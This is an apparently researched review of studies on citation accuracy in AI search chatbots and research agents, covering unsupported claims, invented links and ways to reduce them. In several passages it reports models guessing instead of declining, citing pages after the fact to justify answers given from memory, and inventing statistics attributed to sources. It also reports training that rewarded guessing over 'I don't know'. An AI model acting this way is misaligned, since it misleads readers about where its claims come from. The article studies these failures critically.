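In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight chatbots that can search the web. The results appeared the following month in the Columbia Journalism Review, in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave each chatbot excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

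This test asked chatbots to trace a quotation to its source, which most people do not use them for. It did not compare the claims in an answer with the cited page, so a chatbot could fail it and still cite accurately when explaining a subject, or pass it and cite inaccurately. Some publishers had also blocked the programs that collect pages for the chatbots. In those cases the chatbots may have been right to decline, but most of them guessed. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and never declined to answer. The overall figure gives Grok 3 the same weight as far more popular products. The researchers warn against applying their findings to all models or news organisations, and note that their test may not reflect how people normally use these tools.

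The task was reasonable, because the researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. Most of the AI tools still could not do it. The researchers also found many faulty links. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages, and some of those addresses had apparently never existed.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring support. It tested nine AI search products and research agents in August 2025 with 303 questions. Specialists in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied 135 of them, and the other 168 concerned public debates and were often worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. When GPT-5 used ordinary web search, 58.9% of the statements that addressed the question had no support in any page it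 listed, and only 31.4% of its citations supported the statement they were attached to. When the same model worked as a research agent, 12.5% of such statements were unsupported, so the way a product searches and cites can matter as much as the model.

The 58.9% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers could not read about 15% of the pages, and any statement that depended on one of these would count as unsupported. Their model judge also agreed only moderately with people, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks, where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the questions called for arguments, which are harder to match to a page than a date or a measurement.

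### Journalists' verdicts on news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists judge whole answers instead of single claims. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, a significant problem with sources in 31% and a significant inaccuracy in 20%.

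A "sourcing" problem could be a page that did not contain the claim, an answer with no links, or a phrase like "according to BBC News" with nothing to back it up, so the 31% is not a rate of unsupported claims. Gemini accounts for much of that figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%.

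Gemini's result may partly reflect how the journalists phrased their questions. They began each one with an instruction to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, which people rarely do. Gemini often named the broadcaster in its answer but linked to someone else's page or to none, and the EBU suspects that the instruction caused this. The journalists also had an interest in the outcome, because they were judging how AI companies treated their own employers' work.

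Some of the errors were obvious, though. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in late May 2025 who the Pope was, it named Francis, who had died in April. One of the two links in the answer led to the Wikipedia article about Yle.

An earlier BBC test, in December 2024, allows a rough comparison over six months. The share of answers to BBC questions with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, but the two rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, and the first used paid versions of some products while the second used free ones. No later round seems to have appeared by mid-2026. When the EBU called for rules on AI in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results.

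The chatbot figures from all three tests therefore describe products from 2025 and may be a poor guide to models released since the summer of 2026. None of these teams ran the same checks on text written by people, so the support rates have no human baseline. Newspaper articles and encyclopedia entries also contain claims that their sources do not support, and until somebody counts those in the same way, it will be hard to say whether one unsupported claim in nine is worse than a careful human writer's rate.

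## Are long reports by research agents better sourced?

A long report by a research agent usually contains more well-sourced facts than an ordinary AI search answer, because it has many more links. It is less clear whether each link is more likely to support its sentence. In the August 2025 test by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 made far fewer unsupported statements as a research agent than with ordinary web search. Other tests have found no consistent advantage.

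### More links, but not better ones

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave the same 100 research tasks to four research agents and 12 ordinary models with web search. Experienced specialists in 22 subject areas wrote the tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and the researchers collected the reports in April and May 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out each statement that had a link, merged repeats of the same fact, and judged whether the text of the linked page gave enough evidence for the statement. In a check of 100 statement-page pairs, it accepted 96% of the pairs that people accepted and rejected 92% of those that people rejected.

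| Product, spring 2025 | Linked statements with support | Supported statements per report |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 81.8% | 33 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 with search | 87.8% | 4 |
| OpenAI: research agent | 78.0% | 41 |
| Perplexity: Sonar Pro | 78.7% | 15 |
| Perplexity: research agent | 90.2% | 31 |

The two Google products make the fairest comparison because they ran on the same model. Their links were equally accurate, but the agent's reports had more than three times as many supported statements. The agent's reports also had more unsupported statements, roughly 25 each compared with seven for the other product. OpenAI's agent was less accurate than GPT-4.1 with search, while Perplexity's agent was more accurate than Sonar Pro.

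The percentages cover only statements with a link. *ReportBench* (2025) covers statements with and without links in reports that survey academic research. The cited source matched 78.9% of the linked statements from OpenAI's agent and 72.9% of those from Google's, similar to the results above. But the average report from OpenAI's agent also had 39 statements without a link, and the average report from Google's had 50. Readers would have to find sources for those themselves.

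### The right page without the fact

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. A page about the Tarnby P40 that has no torque figure would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

The researchers work at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. They built their own research agent, so their results do not describe the research products that companies sell. They ran the agent with 14 models, 11 of which were frontier models, meaning the most capable ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows seven of these 11.

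| Model | Attempts that produced valid citations | Link opens | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
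| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 frontier models, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, averaging 55% across the models. A reader who glances at a linked page will therefore usually find something that looks right, but checking whether it supports the claim requires finding the fact on the page.

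The other three were open models, and they often failed at an earlier stage. They produced a report with valid citations in only 17% to 40% of attempts.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that give more citations are less accurate because they have to combine facts from more pages. GPT-5 Mini, which gave especially many citations, did have the lowest support rate of the frontier models. But the comparison is mainly between three companies' models, which differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

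The method could have made the support rates too low in two ways. When a passage had a citation only at the end, the software applied it to every sentence in the passage. Writers often intend this, but it meant that the model's own comments and conclusions were also checked against the cited page. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they do not report how often they agreed with it.

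Long pages could have caused further errors because the judge received only 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words, when deciding whether it was on topic. The paper doesn't specify whether the same limit applied when the judge checked the facts.

The test may also have been smaller than it appears. Onweller and colleagues report 130 questions, taken from *DeepResearch Bench* and from BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. But 130 attempts could not produce success rates of 83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% and 16.7%. All 14 rates match a whole number out of 30, which suggests that each model may have attempted only 30 questions. In that case, one open model's results would come from only five reports. Differences of a few points between models would mean little, although the 38-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is harder to attribute to chance.

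### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also tested two of the models with seven different limits on the number of tool calls, which are actions such as running a search or opening a page. The table gives the share of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
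| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average fall was 42 percentage points, which the researchers write as "42%". At every setting, at least 92% of links opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic.

More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between two and ten calls. Its score then changed little up to 100 calls and dropped again at 150. In the main test, where the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, which is higher than its score at any setting from 10 calls upwards in the search-depth experiment. The two tests must therefore have differed in their questions or in some other way. Claude's scores were closer, at 54.2% in the main test and about 58% to 62% in the search-depth experiment at 50 calls or more.

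The paper does not give the number of questions or claims in this experiment. Most of Claude's percentages fit totals of about 40 to 50 claims per setting, although multiples of those totals would fit too. If the first and last settings had 45 claims each, the margin of error on Claude's 22-point fall would be about 19 points, or more if unsupported claims tend to occur in the same reports. The steady decline across the settings makes chance a less likely explanation. GPT-5.4's fall is too large for chance to explain, but its exact size is doubtful.

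The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model is more likely to mix up its sources as it collects more text. The decline could also come from a change in what the model writes. After two calls, it has little to write about beyond the main facts on a page or two, but after 100 it can make more specific claims and compare sources, and those sentences are harder to match to a single page. Longer searches may also reach longer documents, which would matter if the judge saw only part of each one. A better test of overload would have the model write about the same facts each time and vary only the number of other pages it had read. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instead attempts to trace such mistakes to particular parts of three open-source agents.

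The experiment gives readers a reason not to treat a long search as a sign of accuracy. It doesn't show that a short search gives a better answer, since a two-call report could have excellent citations and still leave out most of what the reader needs.

### Invented and dead links

Almost all the links in that study opened. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) found many more links that didn't open in older reports. It covered links from ten of the systems in *DeepResearch Bench*: two research agents and eight ordinary models with search.

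A program requested each address. If the site returned an error or did not respond, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the researchers classed the address as a dead link, because it had once existed. If there was no copy, they classed it as an invented link.

Each system invented between 3% and 13% of its links, and between 5% and 18% failed to open, including the invented ones. The table shows five of the ten systems.

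| Product, spring 2025 | Links tested | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI research agent | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary models. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's product, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than any of the four ordinary OpenAI models in the test. The 10.7% therefore mostly reflects one Google product in April 2025 rather than research agents in general. An average report from that product had 113 links, of which about 15 were invented and six were dead. In real chatbot conversations, the share of invented links appears to be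 only 1% to 2%.

The Wayback Machine does not hold every page, so the test counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before anybody saved it, which pushes the estimate up. The delay before the check could push it up further, because some links may have been almost a year old by then and unsaved pages could have disappeared in the meantime.

The program also counted failed connections as broken links. Rao and colleagues later took 65 addresses that had failed to connect in another part of their study and tried them in a real browser. Of these, 34 led to a working site, though some of those sites blocked access. Any such address without a saved copy would have counted as invented in the main test.

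Other errors lower the estimate of invented links. Many academic publishers refuse automated visitors, and the researchers did not count those refusals as failures. In their browser check, most such addresses led to another access barrier on a working site. An invented address on the same site might get the same response, so the check shows that the site exists but not that the page does. Rao and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, but they acknowledge in a footnote that gaps in the archive inflate it, so it is safer to treat the figure as approximate.

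None of the roughly 110 broken links from the four ordinary OpenAI models had a saved copy in the archive, so the researchers classed them all as invented and suggest that the models may have written the addresses without finding them in a search. Saved copies could also seem to be missing if the addresses were real but had a tracking tag added to the end, because the archive might hold the pages only under their plain addresses.

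### Differences between academic fields

Rao and colleagues put questions written by experts in 32 fields to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with web search. Of the 168,021 web addresses the models gave, 8.2% failed to open. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, with 10.8% in healthcare and medicine and 6.1% in engineering and technology. The gap between fields could be larger for a single model. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

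These addresses seem to include pages that the answers never cited, because the researchers took them from each system's record of its searches. The differences between fields may therefore reflect the condition of each field's websites more than how carefully the models cite. Rates can also vary widely within a broad field, so the engineer with the pump can't tell from the lower rate for engineering how often links to old service manuals fail.

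### What happens when models check their own links?

Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a small program called urlhealth, which tests whether a link opens and looks for a saved copy if the site reports that the page is missing. The models could use it to check their links and replace bad ones before finishing an answer. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of confirmed broken links fell as follows.

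| Model | Without urlhealth | With urlhealth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Replacing bad links may not account for all of these large improvements. Only 2.4% of the addresses that GPT-5.1 proposed while it had the tool were broken, even counting any it later dropped. It also worked with far fewer addresses, about 11 per question compared with 46 in the larger test. Some of the fall may therefore have come from comparing a long list of search results with a shorter list of links chosen for an answer.

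The tool also labelled 10% to 20% of the addresses "unknown", usually because a site blocked it or limited its requests. The researchers opened 600 unknown addresses from the earlier answers in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same was true here, another 1% to 2% of all links were broken.

A model also has to act on the tool's results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses already marked as bad. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its links still did not work.

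A link can work without supporting the claim it is cited for. urlhealth does not read the page, and Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement links supported the claims. A model could pass the check by replacing an invented address with a pump manufacturer's home page. Onweller and colleagues found that nearly all links worked but support for the claims was weak, so removing broken links solves only the easier part of the problem.

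Broken links also make the scores in *DeepResearch Bench* harder to interpret. The model judge found support for 81.4% of linked statements in the reports from Google's agent, but when Rao and colleagues later tested the links in the same reports, 18.5% failed to open. Both figures could be right if many of the pages disappeared after the first test. But if Du and colleagues excluded pages that would not open, and the same share of links was already broken, only about 66% of linked statements had a page that both opened and supported them.

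### Why do the scores differ so much?

Three tests in 2026 included Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different agent or set of tools. Its citations scored 54% in the test by Onweller and colleagues, 56% in *DRACO* (2026) and about 5% in *DREAM* (2026). The first two scores are close but measure different things.

*DRACO*, by staff at Perplexity, uses 100 tasks adapted from requests by the company's users. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, with about 39 on average, and a model judge marked each one as met or not met. About five criteria per task concerned citations, mainly whether the report cited the right primary documents. Each criterion carried a number of points, and some bad practices lost points:

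> Score = points earned, after any penalties ÷ all points available for good practice

If a report on executive pay cites a newspaper that gives every figure correctly, it could score 100% in *DeepResearch Bench*, because the page supports the statements, and still lose points in *DRACO* for not citing the company's official filing. Another report could cite all the right documents but misquote them in places that the citation criteria do not cover.

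Two versions of Claude ranked in opposite order in two tests that defined a good citation differently. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, Opus 4.5 scored 77% and Opus 4.6 scored 54%. For citations in *DRACO*, Opus 4.5 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 56%. The tests also used different tools and questions, so the definition of a good citation may not be the only reason for the reversal.

Perplexity's own research agent came first in *DRACO*, with 65% for citations, compared with 52% for Google's agent and 46% for the better of OpenAI's two. Perplexity has an obvious interest in that result, but its staff chose requests from users who had seemed unhappy with an earlier answer, and sent tasks back for revision if its agent scored above 90%. Both steps should have made the test harder for its own product. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, which varied with the model used as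 the judge. Perplexity's agent came first with each of three judges, but its overall score, which covers more than citations, was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 50.4% with GPT-5.2.

The open-source agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5% in *DREAM* because it rarely attached sources to its claims, which lowers the score. The same agent had the best factual accuracy of the three tested, with a score of 58. *DeepResearch Bench* judges only statements that have a link, so missing links do not lower its percentages.

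Research agents scored 78% to 90% in *DeepResearch Bench*, while frontier models scored 39% to 77% in the test by Onweller and colleagues. This gap is harder to explain, because both tests measured whether a page supports a claim and they shared some questions. *DeepResearch Bench* tested finished commercial products, while Onweller and colleagues tested newer models in a home-made agent. *DeepResearch Bench* judged only statements that a model had matched to a link, while Onweller and colleagues also applied links to earlier sentences. They may also have shown the judge less of each page, and some of their questions came from BrowseComp. No system appears in both tests, so the lower scores do not show that research agents became less accurate between 2025 and 2026.

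### Newer agents

Most of these systems have since been replaced. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It measured coverage, the share of relevant facts from a hidden list that each report included, but did not score citations. Claude Opus 5 with ordinary web search did best, at 57.0%, compared with 49.5% for OpenAI's older o3 research agent. An ordinary model with search can now cover more than a dedicated research agent from a year or so earlier, so a product's label is a poor guide to how thorough its report will be.

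More recently, AIMultiple, an industry analysis site, counted broken links in 20 reports from each of five AI tools. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Exa Agent had the fewest, with 14 each, or less than one per report. Google's Gemini CLI had the most, with 63, or about three per report, even though it cited sources least densely. The count covered only missing pages and badly formed addresses, so it doesn't show how often the working links supported the text.

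## At which step do citation errors arise, and what reduces them?

Citation errors can arise at any step, from deciding to search to placing the links. In a step-by-step study of three research agents, most errors in the finished report arose at the end, when a model combined notes from many pages. Several remedies reduce citation errors, but they often make the system more expensive to run or make it answer less.

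### Does searching improve the answer?

Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search and reran them with search off. A model judge scored the answers on a scale up to 5. The table shows the scores for factual accuracy.

| Model | Prompts it searched for | With search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
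| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Searching helped three of the models. Claude's answers became more complete but slightly less accurate and less relevant.

All four models scored highest on the prompts they answered without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when their memory is enough, but those prompts may have been easier, and the comparison doesn't show whether searching would have improved the answers.

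The scores are not very reliable. Three of the researchers rated 30 answers, and the judge came within one point of their median accuracy rating in 67% of cases. Two random ratings on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. The researchers' agreement with one another on accuracy was 0.005, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude's drop of 0.12 points is therefore weak evidence that searching harms its answers, although the gains of 0.5 to 0.7 points for the other models are harder to dismiss.

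Some search services also drew heavily on a few websites. In the donated conversations, the top ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow ranked high in Claude's results, though this may partly reflect what Claude's users ask about. If the right torque for the engineer's pump appears only on a forum that the service leaves out, later steps can't recover it.

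### Pages that the model found but did not cite

To see where claims came from, Amani and colleagues checked each one against the links directly after it, then the answer's other links, and finally pages the search had returned but the answer had not cited. The nearest links supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the product and setting. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in uncited pages. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page.

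A reader who opens the links can't tell the last two groups apart, because both look unsupported. But if the search returned a page that supports the claim, adding the link would fix the problem. Some of the unsupported claims in tests of AI search answers probably came from a page that the answer didn't link, and were not invented.

Claims with no retrieved support had the lowest accuracy scores in every product. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, they averaged 2.84, compared with 3.33 for claims that matched an uncited page and 3.47 for claims that matched the nearest link. For Claude, the uncertainty was too large to confirm a difference.

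These scores may be partly circular. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, searched the web before scoring each claim, so it may have marked down true claims that are hard to find online. The chatbot's own search would tend to miss the same claims.

The judgements of support are more reliable than the accuracy scores. They matched the majority view of three people in 93% of cases, although this check again covered only 30 examples. To keep donated conversations private, the researchers used a different judge for each company's chatbot, so small differences between products mean little. Some of the conversations were years old, so the pages may have changed since then.

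### Four kinds of error in a research agent

A research agent often consists of several language models with separate jobs, each also called an agent. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. An error at one stage can carry through to all the later ones.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received. They studied the three top-ranked open-source systems on *DeepResearch Bench* in May 2026, MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, using 20 of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 mini judged the sentences and sorted the errors into four types. The examples come from AI-Q.

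| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's material does not support the sentence | A report credited a Japanese study of food safety with points that were missing from the agent's notes |
| Uncited input reliance | The support comes from a note that has no source | A sentence about AI models for investing repeated a note that cited nothing |
| Uncited output | The note had a source, but the agent dropped it | A note about Berkshire Hathaway's holdings cited the company's 1992 letter, and the report repeated the point without the link |
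| Insufficient citations | The agent kept only some of the sources it needed | A cited press release gave PwC's $1 billion investment in AI, but not the added figure of 0.5% of annual fee income |

A hallucination in this sense may still be true. The Japanese study discussed some of the points missing from the notes, so the model may have learned them in training. The other three types are record-keeping failures, in which the agent had material that supported the sentence but lost track of its source or never had one.

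### One page goes well, several go badly

The next table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts with an error, by task.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all the pages from one search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
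| Drafting the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

A model that summarises one page has only one possible source to cite. When it summarises several pages, it has to determine which facts belong together and attach the right link to each. It can easily combine a number from one page with a description from another and cite only one of the two pages.

Model quality alone doesn't explain this pattern. MS-Agent used a very small model, GPT-5 nano, to summarise single pages, and that task had the lowest error rate in the table. TrajectoryKit used the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for every task, and its error rate rose from 14.9% for single pages to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for the final report. Model quality still matters, since gpt-oss-20b made far more errors than GPT-5 nano on single pages. Hirsch and colleagues did not swap models between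 tasks, so they could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task.

### Why the last agent gets most of the blame

Many faulty notes never reach the reader, because the orchestrator doesn't use them. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also traced each unsupported sentence in the final reports back through the system. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors came from the orchestrator and 14.8% from the researcher, even though the researcher's error rate was more than twice as high. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

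The other two systems failed differently. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator caused 52.6% of the errors and the agent that drafted the report caused the rest. Some of MS-Agent's links led to its internal notes instead of web pages, which a programmer could presumably fix. In TrajectoryKit, every error came from the orchestrator, and nearly all were hallucinations. The orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a source.

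The tracing method makes the last agent, the orchestrator, look worse because it checks that agent first and stops as soon as it finds a mistake. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the fact's link, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of faulty sentences in which the orchestrator made a mistake, whether or not an earlier agent had also made one.

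The judge was also fallible. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same label as the human annotators 76% of the time.

### Citations attached after the fact

A model can also answer from memory and then cite a page that seems to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. In 2024 they tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. They copied short phrases from the model's answers into other pages and asked the questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered page in 12% of cases if the page was unrelated to the question, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

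These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the test did not measure how often the model would have cited the same pages without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan added that comparison in September 2026, in the study that included the question about the Joker. For pages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the rate was 100% even without the added words, so a high raw rate for such pages does not show that those words had an effect.

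For relevant pages that the model had not cited, the effect was real but smaller than in the older test. One citation in seven moved on two of the Wikipedia question sets, 9% moved on the third, and 3% moved on a set built from ordinary web text. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, which could account for much of the gap. Some of the moves may also have been reasonable, since a model told to answer only from the pages could justifiably cite a page once the words were on it.

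Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more, but the agents were given fixed passages and could not search.

Links that a system adds after the model has finished writing may still lead to pages that support the text. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing during writing, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected citations. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74%.

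If the correctness scores apply to the citations each method gave, then for every 100 expected citations, the first method would give about 25 good links and 2 bad ones, and the second about 55 good and 19 bad. The paper's definitions leave this unclear. It defines correctness as a combination of precision and recall, but a method that finds only 27% of the expected citations could score at most 43% on that measure. The first method's 94% score must therefore cover a narrower set of claims.

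### Two small changes to one system

Hirsch and colleagues used their findings to make two modified versions of AI-Q, and tested each on 50 tasks. In one, the orchestrator received extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's error-prone notes. In the other, it still received the notes but was also told not to use information without a citation.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
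|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes add little overhead and seem to help. But each recall figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the five-point gains could be due to chance. The steady quality score suggests that the reports lost little of value. However, the score does not count facts, so the orchestrator could have left out a few that lacked a source without lowering it.

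### Citing exact passages

If the system only links to a long page, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. If it quotes that sentence, a program can at least confirm that the words are on the page.

Small models are poor at choosing the right passages to quote. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to follow every claim with the name of a document and an exact quotation from it. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right passages.

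Many of the quotations were nearly exact, so the researchers had a program replace each one with the closest passage in the cited document. Qwen's passage score rose from 6 to 24 on the biomedical questions and from 13 to 62 on general ones. But its biomedical document score fell from 58 to 49, and the other model, Gemma 3 12B, got worse at quoting the right biomedical passages. They also tried a stricter method that allowed only exact quotations. It retried failed answers up to three times and then discarded them, so some questions would have had no usable answer.

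*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* found that four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, usually cited sources best in blocks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph, rather than in single sentences. The researchers scored citations on precision and recall combined, and compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. The best block size typically scored 40% higher than the smallest. Allowing longer blocks changed the accuracy of the answers by less than 5% in either direction.

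Single sentences often depend on their neighbours. If one sentence names a pump and the next begins "It needs 6 Nm", neither alone supports the claim that the pump needs 6 Nm. Models that had to cite single sentences often compensated by citing many. Statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences had about nine on average, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant.

The test gave the models the complete document containing the answer, which a real search may not find. The researchers also did not measure how long people took to check each kind of citation. Citing a paragraph still seems a sensible compromise, because a paragraph is short enough to read and usually long enough to include the context.

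### A separate checking pass

Some systems check a draft against its sources and send the faults back for correction. In the research agent in *PANINI-DR* (2026), checks on intermediate findings raised the score from 57.3% to 73.3% on one set of 150 questions and from 69.5% to 79.5% on another set of 200. With the checks, the model took in more than twice as much text on the first set and about three and a half times as much on the second. Part of the gain came from extra research that the checks prompted, so a system without checks might also improve with the same budget.

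In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), automatic checking reduced the number of errors by 10 in 64 cases and turned no correct answer into a wrong one. With so few cases, the true rate of such harm could still be almost 5%. In another part of the study, a Qwen model made 33 unsupported claims in 512 cases. It corrected all 33 when shown evidence against them, so it could evidently use the evidence but had not looked for it.

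The reliability of citations also depends on what the checker tests. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compares two kinds of check on 72 Chinese legal research reports. Checking only whether the cited laws and cases existed raised a score for trustworthy citations from 0.743 to 0.813. Also checking whether the report described the sources faithfully and applied them properly raised it to 0.888. After the simpler check, 98% of the cited cases existed, up from 80%, but the cases that remained did worse on faithful description and proper use. The urlhealth tool that Rao and colleagues tested also doesn't check how sources are described or used.

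The fuller check also left the reports' claims with less supporting evidence, because the revision removed some of it along with the bad citations. The reports still covered about as much as before. The trust score seems to be made up of the same three tests that guided the revision, so the measured improvement may be larger than the one a human reader would find.

Asking an agent to reflect on its own report can make the citations worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports from Perplexity's research agent had no citations after the agent reflected on and revised them. Across several kinds of revision, reports from OpenAI's agent lost an average of 11 citations and seven supported claims.

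### Declining to answer

When the search finds no adequate evidence, the safest response is to decline to answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) explains that a system that can decline needs two scores: its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its error rate on those questions. A system can lower its error rate by refusing every difficult question, but this also lowers its coverage.

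Models often make the wrong choice between answering and declining. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Joren and colleagues, who found that large models tend to answer even when the evidence is insufficient. Small models may decline or make mistakes even when the evidence is sufficient.

Training can make this worse. In *EchoSpec* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for matching the official answer. Under this reward, a wrong guess is penalized no more than "I don't know", and guessing sometimes earns the reward. The researchers also tested the model on questions whose evidence they had deleted. It declined to answer 47% of them before training, but only 3% to 14% within 100 training steps.

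A different training reward can make a model better at choosing which questions to decline. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a model that could decline to answer during training. When the researchers forced it to answer the questions it had declined, its accuracy dropped substantially, so it had been declining many questions it would have answered wrongly.

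Prompting takes fewer resources than training, but its effects are less predictable. Khan and Bhuyan told their four models to say "I don't know" if the supplied passages did not contain the answer. The models declined 15% to 52% of the questions, depending on the model and question set. In this test, Search-R1, one of the search agents, declined more often than the model it was trained from, but *EchoSpec* reports that a released version of Search-R1 declined less often than its original. Khan and Bhuyan's instructions and ban on searching may explain the difference, because an agent that would normally search again could follow the instructions only by declining.

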